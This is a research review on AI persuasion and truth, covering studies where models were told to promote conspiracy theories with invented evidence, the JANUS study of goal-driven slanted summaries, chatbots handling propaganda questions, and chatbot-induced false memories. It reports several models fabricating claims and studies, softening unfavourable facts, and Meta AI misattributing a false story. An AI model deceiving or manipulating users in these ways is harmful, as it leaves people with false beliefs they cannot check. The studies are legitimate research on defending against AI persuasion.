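The researchers used language models to fact-check tens of thousands of claims because doing it by hand would have taken far too long. A small OpenAI model split the AI's messages into separate claims, picked out those specific enough to check, and labeled which side each one supported. Perplexity's Sonar then searched the web and scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a claim as explicitly false if it scored below 40. Earlier research found that Sonar's ratings agree well with those of human fact-checkers.

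Sonar judged claims one at a time, so all the AI's sentences about the vaccine would have passed. The problem was a number the AI never mentioned. The method also ignored much of what the AI wrote. The average conversation contained about 35 claims, but only about 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the person's belief. The researchers set aside vague generalities, inferences and political judgments, though a persuader can use these to lead someone from true facts to a false conclusion.

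If believers wrote most of the web pages about an obscure detail, Sonar could also accept a false claim or reject a true one because of where it appeared. The cutoff also affected the results, since a dubious claim that scored 45 didn't count as false. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the comparison between the three versions of GPT-4o, because the researchers checked them all in the same way. The fall from 22.8% to 5.9% is too large to come from small inconsistencies.

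Most of the claims in the bunking conversations were accurate even without the rule. In the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of those conversations raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. This suggests that an AI can promote a conspiracy theory without many outright falsehoods. It doesn't prove that true claims persuade as well as invented ones, because the AI may have been most accurate about the more plausible theories.

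With the rule, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5.1 points. The rule may therefore have done more than remove false claims, perhaps by making the model more cautious or more likely to mention evidence against the theory. The model still made almost as many relevant, checkable claims per conversation with the rule as without it (12.0 versus 12.6 across both directions). The count matters because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

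### Misleading without leaving anything out

An AI can also mislead while including every relevant fact. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models 160 invented scenarios, such as a family choosing health insurance. Each scenario included three facts for a decision and three against it. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models summarized the facts once as a neutral adviser and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families.

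The models rarely dropped a fact. When given a goal, they included 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the unfavorable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% without a goal. But they moved favorable facts earlier and changed the wording. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a plan that covered outside doctors only in emergencies became an "emergency safety net".

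A language model scored the wording of each fact as favoring the goal (1), neutral (0) or working against it (−1). The average score rose by 0.20 when the models had a goal, equivalent to moving one fact in five up by one step. The average rose in all 12 versions. The scores exactly matched a human check 79% of the time, so the average is more reliable than any single score.

Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries, without knowing which had been written with a goal, to test whether people would notice the difference. In 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, they said the summary with the goal gave a more favorable impression than the facts justified. The figure was 14% for the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. The annotators could see all six facts, but a real customer would usually see only the summary. The experiment also didn't measure whether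 anyone's beliefs changed.

### Newer models with permission to invent evidence

In Costello and colleagues' fourth study, which allowed four newer models to invent evidence, any restraint had to come from the developers' own safeguards.

| Model told to promote a conspiracy theory | Argued for the theory | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
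| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to help in another 15.6%. Someone who used it to spread a conspiracy theory would therefore, on average, have made people believe the theory less. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o complied 97% of the time, so a developer can greatly change this behavior between models.

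Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini's lower compliance explains part of its smaller effect. Still, Claude's result suggests that counting an AI's false statements is a poor way to judge how misleading it is.

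A model's safeguards may also cover only some topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalization or child sexual abuse, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Claude's refusals on those topics contrast with its 97% compliance on conspiracy theories, which are less obviously dangerous and often discussed for fun.

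### Chatbots that face questions built on propaganda

Most people who use a chatbot are asking it questions, not talking to an AI assigned to persuade them. Any falsehood comes from the question or from a web page the chatbot finds. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports the results of a July 2026 test of such cases by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

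On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. All six pointed out the mistake in a leading question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed more often than they succeeded.

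NPR judged whether an answer opened with a correct response, analyzed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion, but didn't check every sentence. This is close to a test of global truth, and it revealed a problem that counting false sentences might have understated. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a successful debunking, since a reader might never get that far.

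Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions. The test was also small and in English, and NPR cites research that found models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company, so repeating the test could show an improvement that doesn't extend to other questions.

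The quality of the available sources also seems to matter. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when unreliable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, reported in August that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

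These tests measure what chatbots do when nobody has told them to mislead. Google's Gemini correctly traced the monastery story to a Russian disinformation campaign, but an earlier Gemini model promoted conspiracy theories in 88% of conversations when instructed to. Good answers to ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when someone tries to use it to deceive.

### Who would follow the rule

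In the third study, the researchers wrote the accuracy rule into the hidden prompt, but propagandists write their own prompts and can leave the rule out. Costello and colleagues therefore present it as a proof of concept, not as a defense against determined misuse. A developer can build similar limits into the model itself, as GPT-5.2's behavior suggests, but a propagandist can switch to a more compliant model or remove the safeguards, as researchers did with GPT-4o for the first study. How well the public is protected depends largely on the least restricted model that can persuade people well enough for a propagandist's purposes.

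The rule is more useful for organizations that will follow it but still have a product to sell or a cause to promote. However, the models in the JANUS tests already kept almost all the facts when they had such a goal, so telling them to be accurate might change little. Giannouris and colleagues therefore tried a broader instruction, telling two small models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any of them. This reduced the shift in wording by about 60%, from 0.18 to 0.07 in one model and from 0.23 to 0.09 in the other.

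The models given that instruction had the advantage of a complete list of six facts to cover, which they would lack in most conversations. No such list exists for an argument about the September 11 attacks, just as the listener in the drug example usually has no registry of trials. Someone would have to decide which omissions make an argument misleading, and a model that tried to include everything would write something hard to read.

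Another approach is to warn the listener. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short message explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. A more specific version also told people which answer the AI was trying to get them to accept. Unlike an accuracy rule, a warning can help even when the persuader doesn't intend to be honest. But it doesn't tell people which facts are missing, so they may discount honest arguments along with misleading ones.

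## Does careful thinking make people side with true arguments?

When the prompt writer leaves out an accuracy rule and people get no warning, they have to rely on their own judgment. Psychologists disagree about whether thinking harder helps people tell true arguments from false ones. Some hold that people believe falsehoods mainly because they don't stop to think. Others hold that people think carefully in order to defend what their group already believes, so the ablest thinkers can be the most biased.

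### People who don't stop to think

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a first intuitive answer before accepting it. Psychologists measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle that Trouche and colleagues used. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked how much the ball costs, 65% of people in one study said 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so people who get it wrong usually haven't checked their answer.

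In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand tested whether people who check their answers are harder to fool with fake news. In January 2017, 802 Americans rated the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines on a four-point scale. Some headlines suited Democrats, some suited Republicans, and some had nothing to do with politics.

The researchers compared people by their truth discernment, which is their average rating of true headlines minus their average rating of false ones. Suppose Ben gives true headlines an average of 2.9 and false ones 2.3, so his discernment is 0.6. If he becomes more suspicious of all headlines and his averages fall to 2.4 and 1.8, his discernment is still 0.6. It rises only if the gap between the two averages widens.

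People who did better on the reflection test had better discernment, with a correlation of 0.27 in this study and 0.22 in a second one with 2,644 people. More reflective Clinton supporters were less likely than other Clinton supporters to believe false headlines that suited Democrats. The same was true of Trump supporters and false headlines that suited Republicans, though this was clear only in the second study. If people mainly used reflection to defend their own side, the more reflective ones should have believed those headlines more.

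These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.27 means test scores account for about 7% of the variation in discernment. Age, gender, education and conservatism explained only a little of the link.

Pennycook and Rand also compared people's judgments of the headlines with a separate group's ratings of how likely each was to be true. Reflective people were more doubtful than others of implausible headlines and more inclined to believe plausible ones. They seem to have compared each headline with what they already knew. That works well against fake news, which is often far-fetched because its makers want it to spread. It may not work against a plausible falsehood, and an AI persuader can make a false claim sound plausible.

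### Quick answers and second thoughts

Reflective people might differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, therefore varied how much the same people could think. Participants judged each political headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds and had to remember a pattern of dots, which left them little attention for the headline. The second time, they could take as long as they liked.

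With time to think, people accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The published estimates imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by roughly a third. The improvement was about the same whether or not a headline suited the person's politics. People favored headlines that suited their side, but no more after thinking than before.

Someone who sees the same question twice may assume the researchers want a different answer, but the repetition can't explain the whole effect. Another group judged each headline only once, without time pressure, and also believed fewer false headlines than people who had to answer quickly.

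The same researchers, Bago, Rand and Pennycook, have since cautioned in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* that poor control conditions, or participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted, may have influenced the existing experiments. They also cite research suggesting that analytic thinking makes people judge new information more consistently with their earlier beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, thinking harder may not bring people closer to the truth.

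### Able thinkers who defend their side

The best-known evidence for the rival account comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), in which Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table was about a new cream for skin rashes.

Suppose 200 people who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 71% of those who used it got better, compared with 83% of those who didn't. You have to compare these two rates to get the right answer, but at first glance the cream seems to work because 200 is by far the largest number.

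Other participants saw the same kind of table, but it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. It showed how many cities in each group had more or less crime a year later. The researchers swapped the column headings for some people, so the right answer favored gun control in one version and counted against it in the other.

Across all versions, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. The researchers also tested everyone's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly in the skin-cream version, where politics made no meaningful difference, but only 57% did in the gun-ban version.

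Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fit the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Numeracy seemed to widen the gap by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by noting that one person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy, but someone who disagrees with friends and coworkers can lose their trust. In their view, numerate people therefore worked through the table when the quick answer was bad for their side, and otherwise accepted it. They expect this pattern only on the few questions that have become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for instance.

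Later studies have mostly failed to support the claim about numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they couldn't replicate it. Their experiment tested a way to reduce bias, and a guest writer on Kahan's blog, Cultural Cognition (2017), asked whether it was a convincing replication. But *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which had a large sample, didn't reproduce the result either. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link in a large random sample of Americans, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*.

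It now seems doubtful that ability makes people more biased. People may still favor their own side when they read evidence, as even the less numerate participants did in the original experiment. Careful thinking may do little to change that.

### How different starting beliefs can look like bias

People who judge evidence by whether it supports their side may not be doing so to protect their views. Suppose two people read a study which found that a gun ban increased crime. Before reading it, Ana thought there was a 20% chance that such bans increase crime, Carl thought there was an 80% chance, and both thought there was a 50% chance that the study was sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one gets it half the time.

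| | Ana | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that bans increase crime, before | 20% | 80% |
| Belief that bans increase crime, after | 43% | 92% |
| Belief that the study is sound, before | 50% | 50% |
| Belief that the study is sound, after | 29% | 62% |

Ana now thinks the study is probably flawed, and Carl thinks it is probably sound. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, even though they appear to be judging the study by whether they like its conclusion. A surprising result is a reason to suspect a mistake. Both have also moved toward the study's conclusion, like the people in Guess and Coppock's experiments.

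This explanation fits Kahan's experiment less well, because participants had to say what the table showed, not what they believed about guns. But the table was hard to read, and it makes sense to redo a hard calculation when the answer looks wrong. Numerate people would be more likely to find their mistake on rechecking. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test people who expect one answer but hope for the other.

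Good reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. If Ana is wrong about gun bans, she will reasonably discount sound studies that could have corrected her view.

### Weighing the argument or relying on cues

According to the elaboration likelihood model of psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh the quality of its arguments. Others rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems expert or likable. A patient with medical training who reads an article while deciding about her own operation will probably examine the evidence, while someone half-reading the same article on a bus may just notice that a professor wrote it.

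In this model, careful listeners respond to strong arguments, but a strong argument need not be true. Researchers who use the model usually call an argument strong if people who think about it respond favorably. A false argument can qualify, especially if it includes an invented study with precise results.

Jones and colleagues used the model to predict that students would think harder about claims from an adviser that had always been wrong, which would give truth a larger advantage. But truth's advantage in their first experiment was, if anything, smaller with that adviser, perhaps because distrustful students discounted its arguments instead of examining them.

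Conversational style is another possible cue. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the chatbot gave a false answer in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational chatbot more credible, even when the claim was absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

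In the debunking experiments, by contrast, a model that people rated much lower for rapport was just as persuasive. The elaboration likelihood model may explain the difference. Participants in the debunking experiments had just written down their own reasons for a belief, so they were ready to think about the reply. People in the health experiment asked a ready-made question and may have cared less about the answer.

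### Reminders to consider accuracy

If people share falsehoods because they aren't paying attention, a reminder to think about accuracy should help. In a 2021 experiment described by Nautilus, Rand, Pennycook and their colleagues asked people to consider whether a headline was accurate before deciding whether to share it on social media. This reduced the sharing of false headlines by 51%.

So roughly half of that sharing may have come from inattention. But the experiment measured what people were willing to share, which can change even if their beliefs don't. A reminder also works only if people already know enough to judge whether the claim is true. People who stop to consider a far-fetched headline can often tell that it's false, but if they have just spent ten minutes reading an AI's case for the same claim, they may consider it and conclude that it's true.

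### Thinking style and AI persuaders

Actively open-minded thinking means putting evidence ahead of existing beliefs. About 12 days after the first of the 2024 debunking experiments, 623 participants completed a questionnaire measuring this trait. Costello and colleagues found that the AI's effect was 3.7 points larger for each additional standard deviation of open-mindedness (interval 0.5 to 7.0). The effect was 12.2 points among people one standard deviation below average, which implies nearly 20 points among those one standard deviation above.

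The evidence for this link is fairly weak. A second statistical test compared how well the data fit with and without the link, and the result was almost neutral. People who had changed their minds might also have described themselves as more open-minded afterward. That seems less likely, though, because people who argued with the AI scored about the same as the control group.

The AI in that experiment argued only against conspiracy theories. If it had used invented evidence to promote one, open-minded people might have moved just as far toward it, since they would still have been putting evidence ahead of their own beliefs.

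Jones and colleagues measured students' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking hard. Students who scored high resisted persuasion best. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to persuaders' success. Need for cognition is a different trait from open-mindedness, and these students heard arguments for both true and false answers, so the apparent conflict with the result on open-mindedness may not be real.

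Neither result shows whether careful thinkers side with the truth. Suppose one person moves 12 points toward whatever an AI argues and another moves 6. The second is harder to persuade, but both move as far toward false claims as toward true ones. A thinking style favors truth only if it makes people resist false arguments more than true ones.

Costello and colleagues looked for characteristics that made people easier or harder to persuade when an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories. They compared the final beliefs of similar people who had heard opposite sides. These beliefs differed by 17.5 points among the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and by 39.1 points among the easiest quarter.

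| One standard deviation more of | Change in how far the AI moved people (points) |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | +5.4 |
| Frequency of AI use | −4.2 |
| Education | −1.6 |

More educated people were only slightly harder to persuade, and education is a rough measure of careful thinking. Frequent chatbot users may be harder to persuade because they have seen chatbots make mistakes, though the data can't confirm this. Like the result on need for cognition, these figures measure how easily people change their minds in either direction.

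Danry and colleagues tested cognitive reflection more directly, using deceptive explanations of news headlines. People who scored higher on the reflection test weren't significantly better protected against these explanations, though the test had only three questions and may have missed a modest benefit. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more when a deceptive explanation came with them.

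But readers were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation didn't logically support it. (One sentence in the results says the opposite, but the estimate and the conclusions show that it's a mistake.) People can therefore apply some logic to what an AI tells them, even if a high score on a reflection test doesn't protect them.

### Facts that thinking can't check

The difference between logic and facts helps explain these results. Someone judging a headline checks it against facts from her own memory, but when she talks with an AI persuader, many of those facts come from the AI. Costello and colleagues conclude that people can't check whether each claim is true while they are talking.

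The drug example shows how careful thinking can make things worse when the evidence is invented. The representative made up four trials of a useless drug, and the listener became 99.7% confident that it worked because she reasoned correctly from the reported numbers. A listener who ignored the numbers would have stayed at 50%.

Thinking helps more when every statement is true but something important is missing. In the vaccine example from the previous section, 36 of the 60 people in the hospital had received the vaccine. As with Kahan's skin cream, the solution is to compare rates instead of counts, so a careful resident can ask how many people in the town were vaccinated. But most of Kahan's participants got the answer wrong even with all the numbers in front of them. The resident would first have to notice that a number is missing, and if she asked for it, an AI that is allowed to lie could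 make one up.

A listener can also think about the persuader instead of the argument. She can ignore a case that would sound just as convincing if it were false, as Alexander did with fringe histories. To reason this way, she has to know or suspect that the AI has a side and might lie. Otherwise, she has no particular reason to treat its evidence differently from other evidence.

The most direct solution is to check the facts somewhere else. Liao and Sundar's experiment, which McVerry describes, also tested ways to encourage this. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the chatbot's answer, and some of them were required to click it. Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked the button, so the icon alone wasn't enough.

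When checking was optional, nearly half of participants did it. Those people may have been more suspicious to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking. Every answer in the experiment was false, so we can't tell whether checking would have preserved people's trust in a true one. A check protects people only if it draws on a source that the persuader doesn't control, since an AI that invents a study can also invent a confirmation of it.

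## Do true beliefs last longer and spread further after an AI conversation?

Most of the experiments described so far measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation, before participants could check what the AI had told them. Even if an AI moves people equally far toward true and false claims at first, the true beliefs could last longer, hold up better against correction or reach more people.

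### Why nobody knows how long false beliefs last

Costello and colleagues found that the effect of debunking lasted for at least two months, but there is no matching figure for bunking. Researchers can't ethically let people keep a false belief that the experiment gave them, so they correct it at once. Jones and colleagues told their AI, in its hidden instructions, that students would learn the right answers afterward. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with 1,035 people, measured beliefs only right after the conversation. No experiment seems to have used the same AI to create both true and false beliefs and then left both alone for weeks.

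The closest evidence comes from memory research. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, from a chatbot that posed as a police interviewer. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had arrived on foot. If someone said yes, the chatbot confirmed the answer and added details. People who talked with the chatbot falsely remembered 36.4% of the five false details right afterward and 36.8% a week later.

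The false memories hadn't faded after a week, but the chatbot's effect had shrunk. In a control group that received no misleading questions beforehand, false memories rose from 10.8% to 20.4% over the same week, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of the effect remained, though this figure is rough because each group had only about 50 people. The experiment also had no chatbot that reinforced true memories, so it can't show whether those would have lasted longer. A similar experiment could test this by using equally harmless claims and waiting a week before correcting the false ones.

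### How quickly other effects of AI persuasion fade

Researchers have followed political opinions for longer, because they don't have to correct an opinion about taxes as they would a falsehood. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British adults' opinions remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Among American voters in 2024, chatbots that argued for the other side's presidential candidate had a weaker but still evident effect a month later, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

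These effects faded faster than the effect of debunking in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, but truth may not be the reason. People may remember the one fact that ruled out a conspiracy theory but work out their opinion on a policy afresh each time they are asked. The effects of accurate corrections can fade too. About half of the effect on antisemitic conspiracy theories had disappeared after a month. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI that corrected myths in conversation did better than a textbook at first but lost much of its lead within two months.

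If false beliefs do fade faster, the most likely reason is that people later come across something that contradicts them. But people may not go looking for it, since someone who leaves a conversation feeling well informed has little reason to check what she heard. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

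Correcting one false belief doesn't seem to prepare people well for the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged true and false information much more accurately while a persuasive AI helped them, but their accuracy on new items without it fell steadily over four weeks. Costello and colleagues studied debunking conversations after the assassination of Charlie Kirk. They estimated that 12% of the change in people's beliefs about his death carried over to their beliefs about a church shooting a month later, and 19% to their beliefs about other popular conspiracy theories. These estimates are correlational, and the debunking conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about the church shooting.

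### Correcting people who had just been misled

Because Costello and colleagues corrected the false beliefs in the bunking experiments, they couldn't measure how long those beliefs would have lasted, but they could test whether the beliefs survived a rebuttal. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first AI's hidden instructions. Its task was to find and rebut each false claim.

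This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second. Both groups ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The participant whose confidence in chemtrails GPT-4o had raised from 49% to 99% dropped to 10%.

| Change in belief since the start (points) | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| After bunking | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After bunking and then a correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
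| After debunking alone | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The last two rows suggest that bunking may still affect people's beliefs after a correction. People who were misled and then corrected ended up 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe the theory than people who had only talked with a debunking AI. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance. They could be a case of the continued influence effect, in which a retracted claim still affects people's thinking. But they could also arise because the correcting AI answered only particular false claims, while the debunking AI built the strongest case it could against the whole theory.

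In the fourth study, participants had a correcting conversation after debunking as well as after bunking. It reversed the effect of bunking and preserved the effect of debunking. This may not show an advantage for truth, because the test was much easier for the debunked group. GPT-4o looked for false statements and didn't argue for the opposite conclusion. If a debunking AI had invented a detail about the moon landing, exposing the invention would give people little reason to think the landing was fake. A fairer test would have a second AI argue for the theory after the first had debunked it.

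The correction also had advantages that corrections rarely have outside the experiment. It came immediately, before people could repeat the false claims to friends or search for support, and it came with a warning from the researchers about the first AI. It also came last, and the experiment didn't test whether bunking would undo debunking just as thoroughly if the order were reversed.

The rebuttals probably mattered too, not just the warning, since *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found no clear effect from discrediting an AI in advance. So the false beliefs an AI creates can be corrected, at least within a few minutes.

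### What people were willing to post

The fourth study also tested whether people would pass on what they had come to believe. Before and after the conversation, participants imagined posting publicly on social media, wrote a post about their theory, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers used the median score. One researcher also scored 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models 87% of the time about which side a post took.

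The table shows the percentage-point change in the proportion of participants who wrote a post and rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50.

| Conversation | Posts for the theory | Posts against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking, all four models | −23.9 | +22.2 |
| Bunking, Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.8 | −5.5 |
| Bunking, Grok 4 | +8.5 | No significant change |
| Bunking, Gemini 3 Pro | +4.1 | No significant change |
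| Bunking, GPT-5.2 | −20.8 | Significant increase |

None of the three increases in posts supporting the theory was statistically significant, though Claude's and Grok's came close. Claude had raised belief more than any other model, but few of the people it persuaded became willing to say publicly that they believed the theory.

The researchers' main measure combined each post's position with the likelihood of sharing it. In conversations where the model argued for its assigned side, debunking shifted posts on this measure about three times as far as bunking did. Across all conversations the ratio was 28 to 1, but that is weak evidence of how people respond to arguments, because GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, which brought the average effect of bunking close to zero.

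Costello and colleagues think people are more cautious about what they share than about what they believe. Earlier research found that most people don't want to share inaccurate content and that sharing it harms their reputation. Someone who thinks a theory is 70% likely to be true may still not want to post it in case it turns out to be false. A few doubts could be enough to stop her, and she would have to be nearly certain before she spoke up. The gap between debunking and bunking was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved toward the AI's side, which supports this explanation.

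But concern for reputation favors respectable opinions, which aren't always true. Before the CIA's mind-control experiments became public, someone who posted about them would have risked looking foolish. If caution explains the result, it might also keep people from sharing a correct belief in a real conspiracy.

Posts against the theory may have dropped only slightly after bunking because participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so few would have posted against one in the first place. That can't explain why posts for the theory rose only slightly, since they could have risen much further. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories, though other studies have found that what people say they would share is a fair guide to what they do share.

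### Why false news spread further on Twitter

The best-known study of real sharing, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), found that false claims spread further and faster than true ones. It traced about 126,000 chains of retweets that began between 2006 and 2017, each carrying a claim that at least one of six fact-checking organizations had investigated. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts sped up both kinds about equally, so they couldn't explain the difference. Popular accounts couldn't explain it either, because people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average.

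Vosoughi and his co-authors suspected that false claims spread further partly because they were more novel. They compared the claims with what a sample of users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days, and found that false claims resembled it less than true ones did. Replies to false claims also expressed more surprise and disgust. People who invent stories can make them as surprising as they like, but the researchers didn't show that novelty caused the retweets.

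In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander examined whether false news also travels differently, for instance through longer chains of people. Among stories that had reached the same number of people, the patterns for true and false ones were indistinguishable (Stanford News, 2021). False stories differed mainly in being more infectious, meaning that each person who shared one led more others to share it.

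A small difference in how often people reshare a story can have a large effect on how far it spreads. Suppose each share of a true story leads to 0.8 further shares on average. The expected total, counting the first share, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5. If each share of a false story leads to 0.9 further shares, the expected total is 10, which is twice as many shares from a resharing rate only one-eighth higher.

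Whether false news is more infectious in general is less certain, and the answer seems to depend on which claims researchers compare. The true claims that fact-checkers choose to investigate are ones that sounded doubtful, so they may not resemble ordinary true news. Vosoughi and his co-authors had three students check 13,240 more chains that no fact-checker had covered, and the pattern was nearly identical. But an algorithm had picked those chains out as rumors, which again leaves out most ordinary news. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) used posts that Twitter users had chosen to fact-check, and found that misleading posts received about 37% fewer retweets than posts that weren't misleading. But *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) found that false rumors about the pandemic spread further on average than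 true ones.

### How people can be cautious while falsehoods spread

Even if false news spreads further, most people may still be reluctant to share it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who see a true story share it, compared with 17 of every 1,000 who see a false one. The false story is 70% more likely to be shared, yet more than 98% of the people who saw it didn't share it. Costello and colleagues measured how an average participant's willingness to post changed, whereas the spread of a story on Twitter depends on the few people who share it.

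The two kinds of sharing also take different amounts of thought. Someone scrolling through Twitter can retweet a story in a second without wondering whether it is true. Participants in the experiment had rated the truth of their theory twice and discussed it for about ten minutes before they wrote their second post. This probably worked as a strong version of the accuracy reminder that halved people's willingness to share false headlines in an earlier experiment. Unlike a false story that an AI writes for people to retweet, a conversation in which it promotes a conspiracy theory may therefore make people think about accuracy just before they decide whether to share the theory.

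Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking could have an advantage online even if bunking changes beliefs equally well. Their experiment supports this for people's decisions about whether to post, but it didn't measure how often others would share those posts. If posts for a conspiracy theory are shared more than posts against it, a few people willing to post could still spread the theory widely.

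## Does the advantage of truth shrink as AI persuaders improve?

If a skilled advocate can make any case look strong, skill may matter more than truth as AI models get better at persuading. Some of truth's advantage may come from the mistakes of people who argue for falsehoods, such as contradicting themselves, forgetting details or failing to answer an obvious question. An AI that avoids these mistakes would remove that part of the advantage. But skill can also help the true side, by making a difficult proof easy to follow or by showing that an opponent made something up.

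### Human and AI advisers on the same questions

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. As before, each adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the last conversation, the assigned answer was always the opposite of one that the person being advised had given with about 90% confidence on average.

| Adviser | Success with right answers | Success with wrong answers | Truth advantage (points) |
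|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 |

People chose the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start.

The truth advantage was statistically significant for humans and narrowly missed significance for the AI (p = 0.06), but a direct test found no significant difference between the two advantages (p = 0.27). If truth helped both kinds of adviser equally, a gap at least this large would still turn up about a quarter of the time. There were only 263 last conversations, too few to settle the question.

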